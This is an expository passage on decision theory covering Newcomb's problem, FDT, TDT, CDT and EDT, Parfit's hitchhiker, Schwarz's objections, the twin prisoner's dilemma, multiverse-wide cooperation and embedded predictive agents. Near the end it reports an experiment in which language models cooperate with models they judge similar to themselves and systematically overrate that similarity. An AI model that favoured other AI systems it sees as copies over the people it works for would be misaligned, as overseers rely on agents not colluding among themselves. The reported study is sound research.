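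Yudkowsky also requires the steps to refer only to decisions that the agent definitely faces at some point. This requirement excludes Nesov's coin toss, in which an agent that sees heads never has to decide whether to pay. Strictly, it also excludes the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, since an agent that would take both boxes on seeing the million will hardly ever see it. Yudkowsky nevertheless uses that version against CDT later in the same paper.

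### Gloria

Yudkowsky calls his unbeatable agent Gloria. She knows exactly how a decision-determined problem works. For each decision-type d, she calculates V(d), the expected payoff to an agent of that type, and then makes the decision with the highest V. Against a Predictor that is right 90% of the time, the expected payoff is $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both, so she takes one.

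In a decision-determined problem, V(d) is the same for every agent of type d, because nothing else about the agent affects the payoff. Any rival to Gloria can therefore expect the V of its own type. Gloria's type has the highest V, so no rival can expect more than she can.

Gloria is unbeatable on decision-determined problems almost by definition. She is the agent who picks the best entry in a table, and a decision-determined problem is one in which the same table applies to every agent. Causal agents are unbeatable on action-determined problems for the same reason. Yudkowsky acknowledges this and says repeatedly that he has shown only that someone could build Gloria, not that she is rational.

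The table shows how agents of different types fare, including what the Predictor did for them beforehand. An agent facing the boxes wants to know what *it* would get from each option. To get the answer from the table, it must assume that by choosing now it can also have the decision-type that the Predictor detected earlier.

Yudkowsky would deny that this is an extra assumption. He defines the decision-type by the act the agent performs, so an agent can't be the two-boxing type and take one box. But a causal theorist can agree that anyone who takes one box was the one-boxing type all along, and still hold the past fixed when asking what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. The agent gets Gloria's answer if the earlier type changes along with the choice, and CDT's if only the choice changes. So the proof doesn't settle the dispute over step 6.

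Yudkowsky argues that the causal agent ignores something it knows. He imagines Randy, who can press a brown button for $1,000 or an orange one for $10,000. Pressing the orange button also cancels a $1,000,000 deposit due in his account on Wednesday. If Randy knows about the deposit but ignores it when he decides, he presses orange and ends up $991,000 poorer than if he had pressed brown. According to Yudkowsky, causal agents likewise know that the forecast depends on what sort of decision they make, but don't let this affect the decision. The comparison would be convincing if the choice at 8AM affected the opaque box as the orange button affects the deposit, but both sides agree that it doesn't.

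### Lewis's reply

David Lewis accepts that two-boxers end up poorer. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), he replies that they never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million to take by the time they chose. He writes that "the riches were reserved for the irrational." He says that the Predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, to avoid suggesting that irrationality causes the reward.

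Yudkowsky answers that the Predictor has no interest in whether people are rational. Someone who takes one box because "one" comes before "two" in the dictionary would also get the million. He is right that this Predictor doesn't penalize people for following CDT, but Lewis's argument doesn't require it to. In Lewis's view, taking one box is wrong whatever the reason for it, and the Predictor has arranged for people who will do so to find more money.

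Lewis then tries to show that one-boxers must also accept that a Predictor could make irrational people rich. He imagines that the Predictor changes its policy and leaves the million only for people it expects to make whichever choice EDT rejects. But no such Predictor is possible if the participants know the new policy and trust the Predictor's accuracy. If EDT rejected taking one box, one-boxers could expect the million, so EDT would recommend taking one box. If EDT rejected taking both, two-boxers could expect the million, so EDT would recommend taking both. If EDT rated the two choices equally, the Predictor would never leave the million, and EDT would recommend taking both for the extra $1,000.

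So two-boxers can consistently say that in Newcomb's problem a known reward goes to the irrational choice, and one-boxers can consistently deny that this ever happens. Lewis concludes that the dispute is a standoff. *Richness and rationality*, a later article on the same argument, also concludes that the argument doesn't settle whether CDT is an adequate theory.

In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) finds Lewis's kind of reply unsatisfying because it shows only that CDT is consistent. He thinks causal theorists do better to point to cases in which they end up richer. Frank Arntzenius devised one about ten baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees gains $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox gains $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether they will win it.

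An agent following EDT always bets on the Red Sox, because it would rather win $2 than $1 if it is going to win, and would rather lose $1 than $2 if it is going to lose. Over ten games, it can expect to lose $7. An agent following CDT ignores the predictor, always bets on the Yankees, and can expect to gain $7.

This is a good reply to someone who uses the taunt to defend EDT. It doesn't work against Gloria, who would also bet on the Yankees, since agents who do so gain 70 cents a game on average.

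### Rachel and Irene

Yudkowsky quotes a dialogue from a 1999 book by James Joyce, the defender of CDT, in which Rachel has taken the extra $1,000 and Irene has refused it. Irene, now a millionaire, asks Rachel why she isn't rich. Rachel answers that she is the type who takes the money, that the psychologist who made the forecast knew this, and that she therefore could not have got more than $1,000. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were the type who refuses. Rachel admits that she does, but says she envies the choice Irene faced, with a million already in the account. She would have taken the $1,000 in that position too.

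Yudkowsky objects that Rachel is wishing only to be someone who refuses the $1,000, which she could have done, and not for different genes or even a particular way of thinking. Her case does differ from the gum problem, where a person with the gene can only wish to have been born without it, but this doesn't make her inconsistent. To become a millionaire, she needed to be the refusing type when the psychologist examined her, and she was deciding what to do afterward.

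Yudkowsky also considers a version with higher stakes, in which a black hole is heading for Earth. The transparent box holds a device with a 5% chance of deflecting it, and the opaque box holds either nothing or a device with a 99% chance. He asks what we would want the person choosing on our behalf to do. Most people would probably feel strongly inclined to take only the opaque box. But a causal theorist who cares about Earth as much as anyone will still think that leaving the first device behind gives up a chance of saving it.

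### Acting on a plan

A case from the philosopher Derek Parfit is Yudkowsky's best answer to the worry that problems in which payoffs depend on forecasts may be too artificial to matter. A selfish driver finds a selfish traveler stranded in the desert and will rescue the traveler only in return for payment in the city. The driver is good at telling whether people mean their promises. Once in the city, the traveler has nothing to gain by paying.

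In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the payment is $1,000, dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. If the driver is equally good at recognizing honest promises, travelers who would pay lose $10,990 on average, and those who would refuse lose $990,000. CDT and EDT recommend not paying, while FDT recommends paying.

In Yudkowsky's telling, the rescue costs the driver $20 in food and gas, so it makes sense to pick up only passengers who will pay. The driver isn't trying to reward irrationality. Yudkowsky concedes that the case isn't strictly decision-determined, because some people blush more easily than others, and some sincerely promise to pay and then don't. Still, the case shows that ordinary self-interest can make other people respond to our future decisions. It leaves open whether a traveler who has already reached the city has a reason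 to pay.

David Gauthier argued that there is such a reason. His *Assure and Threaten* (1994) derives a person's reasons for acting from their overall aim. As MacIntosh (2022) sets out the view, this aim is that one's life go as well as possible, but a rational person needn't judge every act by whether it best serves that aim. They may act on an earlier intention, but this is never rational if they expect it to leave their life worse than if they had never formed the intention.

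Paying the driver passes Gauthier's test, since a traveler who had never intended to pay would probably be dead. Drinking Kavka's toxin also passes, because getting $10,000 and a few hours of illness is better than getting neither. Paying after a lost coin toss fails, since an agent who had never intended to pay would still have its $100. Taking Left in the Bomb case fails too. The test therefore supports some of FDT's recommendations without requiring an agent to sacrifice itself for a policy that has turned out badly.

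Gauthier arrived at this position partly by giving up a stronger one. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) describes two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One regularly threatens to set off a bomb to enslave the other, who responds by becoming disposed to ignore threats. This disposition is good to have because there is no point in threatening someone who won't listen. But in a momentary lapse, the first person threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that ignoring this threat would be rational, even though it would kill them both.

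Some philosophers reject even the limited version. In *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, Levy argues that drinking the toxin doesn't become rational just because it was rational to intend to drink it. The Gloria argument has the same gap, because it doesn't show that having the best decision-type gives someone a reason to act on it now.

### Meacham's cohesive theory

Deciding case by case can also leave an agent worse off when there is no predictor. Meacham discusses a puzzle in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes in two minutes. The first piece is half the apple and is worth 1/2 to her, the second is worth 1/4, and so on. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden and lose 10. Taking any given piece leaves her better off, whatever she does about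 the others. So she takes them all, gaining 1 from the apple and losing 10 from the expulsion.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who presented the case in 2004, blame this on Eve's inability to bind herself in advance to stop, not on decision theory. Meacham replies that their explanation amounts to saying she would do better in a different situation. Other rules would keep her in Eden in her actual situation.

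One such rule, which he calls cohesive decision theory, tells agents to do whatever they would have bound themselves to do at the outset. A comprehensive strategy, S, assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face. The agent rates each strategy by

the sum, over all possible worlds w, of P₀(w given S) × U₀(w)

P₀ and U₀ are the agent's initial beliefs and goals, and "given" can be read evidentially or causally. The agent then performs the act that the best strategy assigns to its present problem. It doesn't need willpower or an earlier plan. The rule is close to UDT, except that it doesn't treat the agent as a computation with several instances.

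Critics asked Meacham why anyone should act on their initial beliefs instead of their current ones. He answers that the strategy already accounts for what the agent has learned, since it can assign different acts to different current beliefs. He adds that the objection begs the question if it assumes that acting reasonably means maximizing expected utility by one's current beliefs. In his view, the theory is justified to the extent that its advice matches our intuitions about cases. This modest defense gives little reason to pay to someone whose intuition is to keep the $100 after tails.

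### Schwarz's objections

In 2018, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz published *On Functional Decision Theory*, which contains parts of a referee report on FDT he had written for a journal. He questions whether followers of FDT do better, and thinks the answer depends on how we measure success.

A blackmailer acts only if she predicts that the agent will pay. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, paying costs the agent $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000. Suppose she targets every agent who would pay and, by mistake, 0.09% of those who would refuse.

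| Average loss among | Agents who would pay | Agents who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone the blackmailer considers | $1,000 | $900 |
| Those she actually blackmails | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

FDT uses the first row and recommends refusing, even after the demand has arrived. If she made this mistake more than once in a thousand cases, FDT would recommend paying. Schwarz thinks someone who has received a demand should use the second row, because not being blackmailed is no longer an option.

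A commenter replied that followers of FDT rarely end up in the second row, so they still do better overall. Schwarz agrees that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population. Sjölander's policymaker would use this kind of average. But Schwarz thinks a better test is to put agents in a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how they got there, and see who does best. He admits that he can't prove this test is better.

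Another defender suggested that someone holding a blackmail letter may be a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's reasoning, and that refusing makes this likely. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. This is a fair answer unless the blackmailer runs a detailed simulation, because the person holding the letter might then be inside it.

Schwarz offers another way to design agents that do well. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than pay, so blackmailers would leave it alone. But pride changes what the agent wants, while FDT is supposed to help agents who want only the money. Schwarz acknowledges that his agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which he thinks practically never arises in a world like ours.

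### A problem with fairness

In Schwarz's Procreation case, a man is deciding whether to have children, which would make his life miserable, though still better than never existing. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, his father would probably have had none, and the man wouldn't exist. Under FDT, he should therefore have children.

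| | Son follows CDT | Son follows FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Father followed FDT | Exists and is happy | Exists and is miserable |
| Father followed CDT | Probably never exists | Probably never exists |

The son does better with CDT if we keep the father's theory fixed. But a family that follows FDT does better than one that follows CDT, because the CDT family dies out. The commenter who defended FDT objected that the story leads to an infinite regress, since every ancestor must have had the same reason to have children, and the first had no ancestor with that reason. This shows that the whole family can't have faced the same choice, but Schwarz's example only requires that a father and his son did.

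Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT appears to do at least as well as CDT and EDT in every "fair" problem. They call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behavior in that problem, but admit that they can't yet define fairness formally. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona, an FDT agent, and punishes everyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on behavior, yet Fiona always loses, while agents following other theories may win. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Fiona's result should be compared with a CDT agent's result in a game built around a copy of that agent, but they have no general method for matching up such games.

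The same difficulty limits the proof about Gloria. The proof assumes that the payoff table stays fixed while she chooses from it. If the problem contains a copy of Gloria, part of the table depends on her choice. In a game where everyone who acts like her copy is penalized, she can't pick the winning entry, because whichever one she picks becomes the losing one. In Procreation, the father serves as the copy.

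Schwarz adds that the two sides of the original dispute will read "depends" differently. A causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome depends on the contents of a box as well as on what the agent does. An evidential theorist will call a problem fair if the outcome correlates with the agent's behavior, and by that standard EDT often does better than FDT. Schwarz grants that in one sense of "fair", followers of FDT do better in many problems over the long run, but he thinks that sense is tailored to FDT.

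### Would a causal agent rewrite itself?

Yudkowsky also has an argument that doesn't rely on a neutral measure of success. He claims that CDT fails by its own standard, because a causal agent that could edit its own code would stop using CDT. He calls an agent "reflectively inconsistent" if it wishes it had a different decision algorithm. He thinks this is a fault in a decision-determined problem. It isn't a fault in every problem, since the parent faced with the alphabetical boxes would also want a different algorithm.

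EDT has this fault in a problem he calls Newcomb's Soda. Each participant in a trial drinks one of two sodas, assigned at random. One soda creates an unconscious craving for chocolate ice cream, and those who drink it receive $1,000,000 after the trial. The other creates a craving for vanilla, and those who drink it receive nothing for it. Anyone who eats vanilla also gets $1,000. In the past, 90% of people who chose each flavor had drunk the matching soda. At the time of choosing, an EDT agent values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000. Before drinking the soda, the same agent would commit to choosing vanilla, which is then worth $501,000 against $500,000 for chocolate.

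For CDT, Yudkowsky imagines Reena, a causal agent who expects to face Newcomb's problem. Before the Predictor examines her, she would gladly rewrite herself to take one box. She may not know which problems she will face, so she resolves to do whatever Gloria would do in any problem that is decision-determined but not action-determined. Gloria and Reena already agree on action-determined problems, so he concludes that Reena has turned herself completely into Gloria.

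That conclusion is too strong, because Reena's reason for rewriting herself is causal. Suppose she can edit her code at noon on Tuesday. If a Predictor will examine her on Wednesday, the edit affects its forecast. But if a Predictor examined her on Monday, the edit can't affect what it put in the box, and taking only that box would cost her $1,000. By her own standard, she should rewrite herself to take one box when the forecast comes after Tuesday noon and both boxes when it came before, whereas Gloria takes one box in both cases.

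Reena may not always know whether the Predictor examined her before or after the edit. Let s be the probability that an accurate Predictor examined her after it. The threshold for s is 0.001, the same as for the chance that a forecast depends on the agent's procedure, so she should program herself to take one box whenever s is above 0.001. If she knows that the forecast was made before the edit, s is zero.

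Yudkowsky partly recognizes this when he says that a causal agent has a "blind spot" once the Predictor has moved, because it then thinks it is too late to change algorithms. Yudkowsky and Soares state the limit more precisely. CDT tells an agent to stop using CDT in future problems but to keep using it in those already under way. They think the correct theory should endorse its own use, and they count CDT's failure to do so against it. Joyce and another causal theorist, Simon Burgess, accept this inconsistency over time as rational.

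In one of Meacham's cases, the Predictor makes its forecast before the agent is born, so nothing the agent binds itself to do can affect what is in the box, however early it acts. A causal agent in that position takes both boxes and has no reason to rewrite itself. The causal version of Meacham's own theory also recommends taking both boxes, because that is what the agent would have bound itself to do.

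Andy's case is similar. The experimenter copies him at 7AM, so a causal Andy would rewrite himself at 6AM but see no point in doing so at 7:30. Yet the simulated Andy also reached 7:30 with the same opportunity, so if Andy's procedure leads him to rewrite himself then, the simulation did so too, and the box is full. Whether this gives him a reason to rewrite himself depends on whether he should treat his own decision and the simulation's as one.

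## Does the premise hold between agents with no causal contact?

Andy and his simulation share a history because the experimenter copied one from the other. On Yudkowsky's account, though, their choices are linked because they both run the same computation, and the link would be the same if two separate civilizations had built them. If he is right, one decision should also settle the choices of agents running the same computation who have no Predictor connecting them and can never exchange a signal.

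### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

The usual test is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each cooperate or defect without communicating, and each cares only about their own payoff. With the payoffs that Soares and Fallenstein used, the agent gets:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Defecting earns the agent 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does, so CDT recommends it. Two players who follow CDT therefore get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

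In the twin version, the agent has conclusive proof that the other player is an exact copy in the same situation. Under joint choice, the agent sets the output of both instances, so it compares a payoff of 2 if both cooperate with 1 if both defect, and cooperates. As in Andy's case, a causal theorist agrees that the copy will do the same thing but treats the copy's choice as fixed, and so defects.

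David Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that the two puzzles are the same problem. In his version, each prisoner may take $1,000, and gets $1,000,000 if and only if the other prisoner leaves the $1,000 behind. If the prisoners are alike, each one's choice can serve as a forecast of the other's. Lewis thought it didn't matter whether anyone makes a prediction, or whether the process that could support one happens before or after the choice. Since he favored taking both boxes, he concluded that each prisoner should take the $1,000. A one-boxer can use the same comparison to argue for leaving it. Carlsmith's twins, who can each send a million or keep a thousand, face this version of the game. Neal instead compares the prisoner's dilemma and voting in large elections to his problem in which one forecast covers a whole population, and he gives the causal answer to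 both.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defended cooperation in 1983 under the name "superrationality." If a symmetric problem has one correct answer, he argued, all ideal reasoners will find it and will know that the others have too. Each should therefore choose the act that is best if everyone chooses it. He tried this on 20 acquaintances, who each made one choice that counted against all 19 others. In each pairing, mutual cooperation paid both players $3 and mutual defection paid both $1, while a lone defector got $5 and a lone cooperator nothing. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, and the six cooperators earned $15 each. If everyone had cooperated, each would have earned $57.

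Hofstadter's result shows that his premise may fail for a particular group of clever people, even if ideal reasoners all reach the same answer. Yudkowsky presents TDT as a formal version of superrationality that allows mutual cooperation "under certain circumstances." TDT doesn't assume that the other player is ideally rational, but the agent has to judge whether the other player's choice depends on the agent's own procedure.

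### How much likeness is enough

Suppose the other player runs the agent's procedure on the same input with probability s. Otherwise, the other player chooses independently and cooperates with probability q. Under TDT, the agent's options are worth:

Cooperate: 2s + 2q(1 − s)

Defect: s + (1 + 2q)(1 − s)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 2s − 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 1/2. The value of q doesn't matter because, with these payoffs, cooperating always takes 1 from the agent and gives the other player 2. In effect, the agent gives up 1 for a chance s of gaining 2. In Newcomb's problem, where the possible gain is a thousand times the amount given up, the threshold is only 0.001.

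Under EDT, the agent asks how likely the two players are to act alike. If this probability is r whichever act the agent chooses, the expected value of cooperating is 2r and that of defecting is r + 3(1 − r), or 3 − 2r. Cooperating is better when r is above 3/4.

The two thresholds agree if independent players cooperate half the time. The players then act alike whenever they share a procedure and half the time when they don't, so r = s + (1 − s)/2.

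| Chance of a shared procedure (s) | Chance of acting alike (r) | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The row for r = 0.8 gives the same values as Soares and Fallenstein's opponent, who matches the agent 80% of the time.

If independent players cooperate at a rate other than 1/2, the chance of acting alike depends on what the agent does. For example, suppose they always defect and s is 1/2. The other player then matches the agent half the time if the agent cooperates and every time if the agent defects. These chances still average 3/4, and the agent is still indifferent.

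Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, build a general definition of equilibrium on a similar idea. Everyone starts with the same strategy, and one player considers switching to another. Each of the other players makes the same switch with probability b and otherwise keeps the original strategy. The original strategy is an equilibrium if the player can't expect to gain from any switch. This is the standard Nash equilibrium when b is 0, since no player can gain by changing alone, while only the best common strategy qualifies when b is 1.

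With the payoffs above, a player who abandons mutual defection expects 2b instead of 1, and one who abandons mutual cooperation expects 3 − 2b instead of 2. Mutual defection is therefore stable when b is below 1/2, and mutual cooperation is stable when b is above 1/2.

The threshold isn't always so clear. Suppose a lone cooperator lost 2 instead of getting nothing. Abandoning mutual defection would then be worthwhile only if b were above 3/4, while mutual cooperation would still be stable above 1/2. Between those values, both are equilibria. At b = 0.6, for example, neither players who expect defection nor players who expect cooperation have a reason to change.

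Larger groups need closer likeness. Kundu and colleagues prove that, at an equilibrium, nobody falls short of the best common strategy's payoff by more than

R × (1 − bⁿ⁻¹)

where n is the number of players and R is the gap between a player's best and worst payoffs. The term bⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that everyone else makes the switch. At b = 0.9, this chance is 90% with one other player but only about 35% with ten.

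### Nobody has inspected the agent

In Newcomb's problem, the agent can use the Predictor's record to estimate s. The other player in the prisoner's dilemma isn't trying to predict anything, so the agent has to estimate s without such a record.

A record of acting alike isn't enough. Suppose two strangers each defect 90% of the time, independently. They will act alike in 82% of games, since both defect in 81% and both cooperate in 1%. That is above 3/4, but s is zero, and a stranger who cooperates should expect the other to defect nine times in ten. EDT and TDT both recommend defecting here. As in Newcomb's problem, the theories can disagree if the players' acts correlate through a common cause other than a shared procedure.

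Altair draws the timeless diagram for an opponent whose procedure is unknown. One node represents the output of TDT, which determines the agent's act and, if the opponent also runs TDT, the opponent's act. A second node represents any other procedure the opponent might run. The agent can't rely on dominance here, because the opponent's act may change with its own. If the agent knows that the opponent runs TDT, it cooperates. If the agent has no reason to think they are alike, dominance applies again and it defects. It also defects against an opponent who is certain to cooperate regardless.

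Altair describes a program, devised by Moshe Tennenholtz, that reads its opponent's source code and cooperates exactly when that code is the same as its own. Slepnev's version cooperates if it can prove from the code that its opponent will. Two programs of this second kind cooperate with each other even if their code differs, but they also cooperate with opponents they could safely exploit. These programs aren't good evidence for joint choice. The opponent reads the program, so submitting it affects what the opponent does, and a causal theorist could therefore submit one too.

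Kundu and colleagues tested how AI systems respond when they are only told how alike they are. They gave nine large language models a single-round prisoner's dilemma and a similarity score between 0% and 100%, and sampled each decision ten times. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, all but one defected essentially every time. Six models always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, and first reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores.

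Many of the models' written explanations treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. Most of these assumed that the other player would otherwise defect, but a few assumed it would do the opposite of whatever the model did. With the payoffs used here and a score of 60%, cooperating is worth 1.2 on either assumption, while defecting is worth 1 on the first and 1.8 on the second. So at the same score, a model should cooperate under the first assumption and defect under the second.

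The experiment shows how these models reason, but it doesn't test whether cooperating was right. The source of the score made little difference, and some models responded to the score even when it was random noise. When models judged similarity themselves by reading another model's reasoning, they systematically rated it as highly similar to their own. An agent that overestimates s will cooperate with players whose choices don't depend on its own.

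Players who share a procedure may still act differently if they have different evidence. Suppose two copies both follow the rule "cooperate if s is above 1/2," but one has read about their common origin and the other about their differences. The first might estimate s at 0.8 and cooperate, while the second estimates it at 0.4 and defects.

### Different roles and more than one good outcome

What counts as both players doing the same thing is less obvious when they have different roles than it is in the twin dilemma. Suppose two copies must each name one of two projects, and they get nothing unless they name the same one. The northern project pays the copy in the north 5 and the copy in the south 3, and the southern project does the reverse. If both follow the rule "name the project that pays me more," they name different projects and get nothing. They would do well with either "always name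 the northern project" or "always name the southern project," but choosing jointly gives them no reason to prefer one over the other. Like Dai's numbered copies, they need to choose a whole policy and share a rule for breaking ties.

Players who are merely similar may not share such a rule. Each might believe that the other reasons the same way and still not know which of two equally good policies that reasoning would lead to. Kundu and colleagues avoid this difficulty by considering only symmetric games, in which everyone has the same options and uses the same strategy.

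Cooper and colleagues allow for different roles by describing likeness as a function from the agent's plan to the probability that another player cooperates. In one version of their case about Dorothea and Theodora, Dorothea takes a drug that has a 20% chance of making her choose at random. If she plans to cooperate with probability p, she cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. Dorothea believes this is also the probability that Theodora cooperates on both of her occasions.

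Planning to cooperate is then worth 2.9 to Dorothea, and planning to defect is worth 2.1. But Theodora doesn't do the same thing as Dorothea on each occasion. To match her sister's 90% overall, she has to cooperate about 95% of the time on each occasion. In the version with three simulations, Theodora's probability on each occasion depends on Dorothea's plan differently. Dorothea needs another reason to choose between the two versions, because her belief that Theodora reasons much as she does fits both.

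### Agents too far away to meet

Caspar Oesterheld, one of Cooper's coauthors, takes this reasoning much further in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017). If the universe is large enough, it contains many agents who reason about decisions much as we do but have different goals. Some may care about what happens everywhere, including places they can never reach. If one of these agents decides to give weight to the others' goals, this is evidence that the others give weight to its goals too. They can all gain from this, as people do from trade, because an agent is sometimes better placed to advance someone else's goal than its own. Oesterheld concludes that each agent should pursue a compromise among the goals of all those whose decisions correlate with its own.

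Distance rules out most of the other reasons for one-boxing. Binding oneself in advance has no effect on an agent in another galaxy, and neither does a decision that comes early in Spohn's sense. Nor can an agent reason "I may be the simulation", since nobody there is simulating anyone. The remaining reasons are the evidence an act provides, for someone who accepts EDT, and joint choice, for someone who accepts TDT.

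The number of agents changes how much likeness they need. Suppose a million agents want more art in the universe and another million want more science. Each can produce 1 unit of what it wants or 2 units of what the other group wants. An artist considers helping science. Let a be the amount by which this raises the chance that each other artist helps science, and let b be the amount by which it raises the chance that each scientist helps art. The total amount of art then changes by about

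−1 − 1,000,000a + 2,000,000b

If a and b are both 0.001, cooperating produces 999 more units of art, even though both values are far below the threshold of 1/2. But if a is 0.003 and b is still 0.001, it produces 1,001 fewer. With so many agents, the artist's own sacrifice hardly matters, so the result depends on whether the scientists' decisions follow the artist's at least half as closely as the other artists' decisions do.

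This is a serious problem for the argument, because agents with the same goals probably resemble each other in other ways. Under TDT, whether to cooperate with distant agents depends on what counts as the same procedure. If an agent's goals are part of its procedure, an artist's exact copies are all artists. Then b is zero, and helping science only reduces the amount of art. If goals are an input to a more general procedure shared by artists and scientists, a and b could be equal. TDT gives opposite advice in the two cases and leaves open which one applies.

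It is also unclear how far the correlation extends. An artist who helps science after following Oesterheld's reasoning learns mostly about agents who have considered the same reasoning, and they may be a tiny share of all agents. The artist also has to guess what those agents want, since help toward goals nobody has is wasted. The artist will never learn whether anyone else cooperated, whereas an agent in Newcomb's problem that is wrong about the Predictor finds out when it opens the box.

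### An agent that predicts itself

If distant agents can't observe each other, they need another basis for their beliefs about how alike they are. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, derive such beliefs from a general theory of learning. In the standard theory, an agent has beliefs about its environment and revises them when it observes something. Their "embedded" agent has beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent itself. It also revises its beliefs when it acts, because its actions are evidence about which universe it is in.

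This allows beliefs about the agent's own policy to be linked to beliefs about the rest of the world. Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons to expect such links. Agents may have a common origin, as organisms with shared genes or AI systems built on one base model do, or they may have found the same solution to a problem independently. Write π for the agent's policy, ν for its environment, including any other agents, and w for the agent's prior probabilities. The strength of the link is then

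log [ w(π, ν) / (w(π) × w(ν)) ]

This is zero if the agent considers the two independent and positive if it thinks they tend to occur together.

The agent evaluates each act by conditioning on it, so it follows a form of EDT. Meulemans and colleagues argue that this achieves much of what FDT was meant to, without requiring the agent to imagine its algorithm returning an output it can't return. But the agent loses TDT's distinction between a shared computation and other kinds of correlation. They acknowledge in a footnote that their measure would also register a link unrelated to similar reasoning. An embedded agent unsure of its genes could therefore still need the tickle defense to justify chewing gum.

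In one model, two embedded agents could come to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agents are identical but don't know it. Each assigns prior probability α to the other being an exact copy, and otherwise assumes the other's policy was drawn independently from the same pool. They put no weight on future rewards, so each round is strategically a one-shot game. They see each other's moves after every round.

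Before the first round, each cooperates only if α is above 1/2, which is the threshold derived above. If α is lower, both defect. But because they both defect, each becomes more confident that the other is a copy. Let m be the prior probability that a policy from the pool would have defected in every round so far against an opponent who did the same. The agents begin to cooperate once

α > m / (1 + m)

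If α is 0.1, for instance, they switch to cooperating forever when m falls below 1/9, and defect forever if it never does. So the two agents may end up cooperating or defecting on the same evidence, depending on their priors.

Meulemans and colleagues defend a high α by appeal to simplicity. A universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity, so a prior that favors short descriptions will favor copies. They also prove that the best-known prior of this kind always links an agent's policy to its environment to some degree. But that link may be far weaker than the agent needs in a particular game, and two agents with no causal contact can't make up for a low α by watching each other's moves.

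An agent with a mistaken view of causation can behave similarly. Meulemans and colleagues describe a standard agent that believes its environment copies its moves. It cooperates because it thinks this will cause the other player to cooperate, and its observations never contradict this belief. So an agent's cooperation with its copy doesn't show that it accepts joint choice.

For a single game, they define an "embedded equilibrium." In a Nash equilibrium, each player assumes that the others would act in the same way if the player deviated. Here, a player's deviation may be a sign that the others are acting differently too. But if both players are certain to cooperate, conditioning on defection runs into EDT's division by zero. To fill the gap, they introduce a *dependency distribution*, q, which gives a probability to every universe that the known relations between the agents allow. The players'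 actual behavior has weight 1 − ε and the dependency distribution has weight ε:

(1 − ε) × actual behavior + ε × q

As ε shrinks to zero, actual behavior determines what to expect after any act the player might really perform, and q determines what to expect after any other act.

For exact copies, q implies that if one defects, so does the other. Defecting is then worth 1 and cooperating 2, so mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium of the single game. It can't be a Nash equilibrium or a correlated equilibrium, another standard concept. In a correlated equilibrium, players act on linked private signals, and a player who ignores their own signal still assumes that the others will follow theirs.

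The result depends entirely on q, which the definition takes as given. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that q could reflect facts of nature, such as kinship, or a designer's decision to make an agent play against itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium whenever q gives at least a 1/2 chance that the other player defects if the agent does.

This condition doesn't require the players to be alike, so the definition doesn't by itself capture the idea that they run the same procedure. Suppose that, according to q, each player defects 90% of the time, independently of the other. If both players actually cooperate, an agent that considers defecting will use q and expect the other to defect with probability 0.9. Defecting is then worth 1.2, so the agent keeps cooperating, even though the players' choices are uncorrelated in q. The definition also doesn't settle the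 dispute over step 6, because a causal theorist will choose a q in which the other player still cooperates when the agent defects.

The theorems about learning have similar limits. In repeated games where the players see each other's moves, Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents approach an embedded equilibrium if they start with the same beliefs and don't rule out the true universe. Agents with different beliefs approach only a "subjective" equilibrium, in which each agent responds well to its own beliefs and sees nothing that contradicts those beliefs.

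In more general settings, where agents may also be unsure about the rewards, being in a subjective equilibrium means very little, because any set of deterministic policies in any environment is a subjective equilibrium under some beliefs. For example, an agent might believe that any change of behavior would be disastrous, and so never make the change that would prove it wrong. Meulemans and colleagues warn that embedded agents may be especially prone to this, because they can treat their own deviation as a sign that they live in a bad universe. They suggest deliberate exploration as a remedy but note that it can be unsafe. Exploration wouldn't help Oesterheld's distant agents, because they would never see how the others responded, however often they changed their own behavior.
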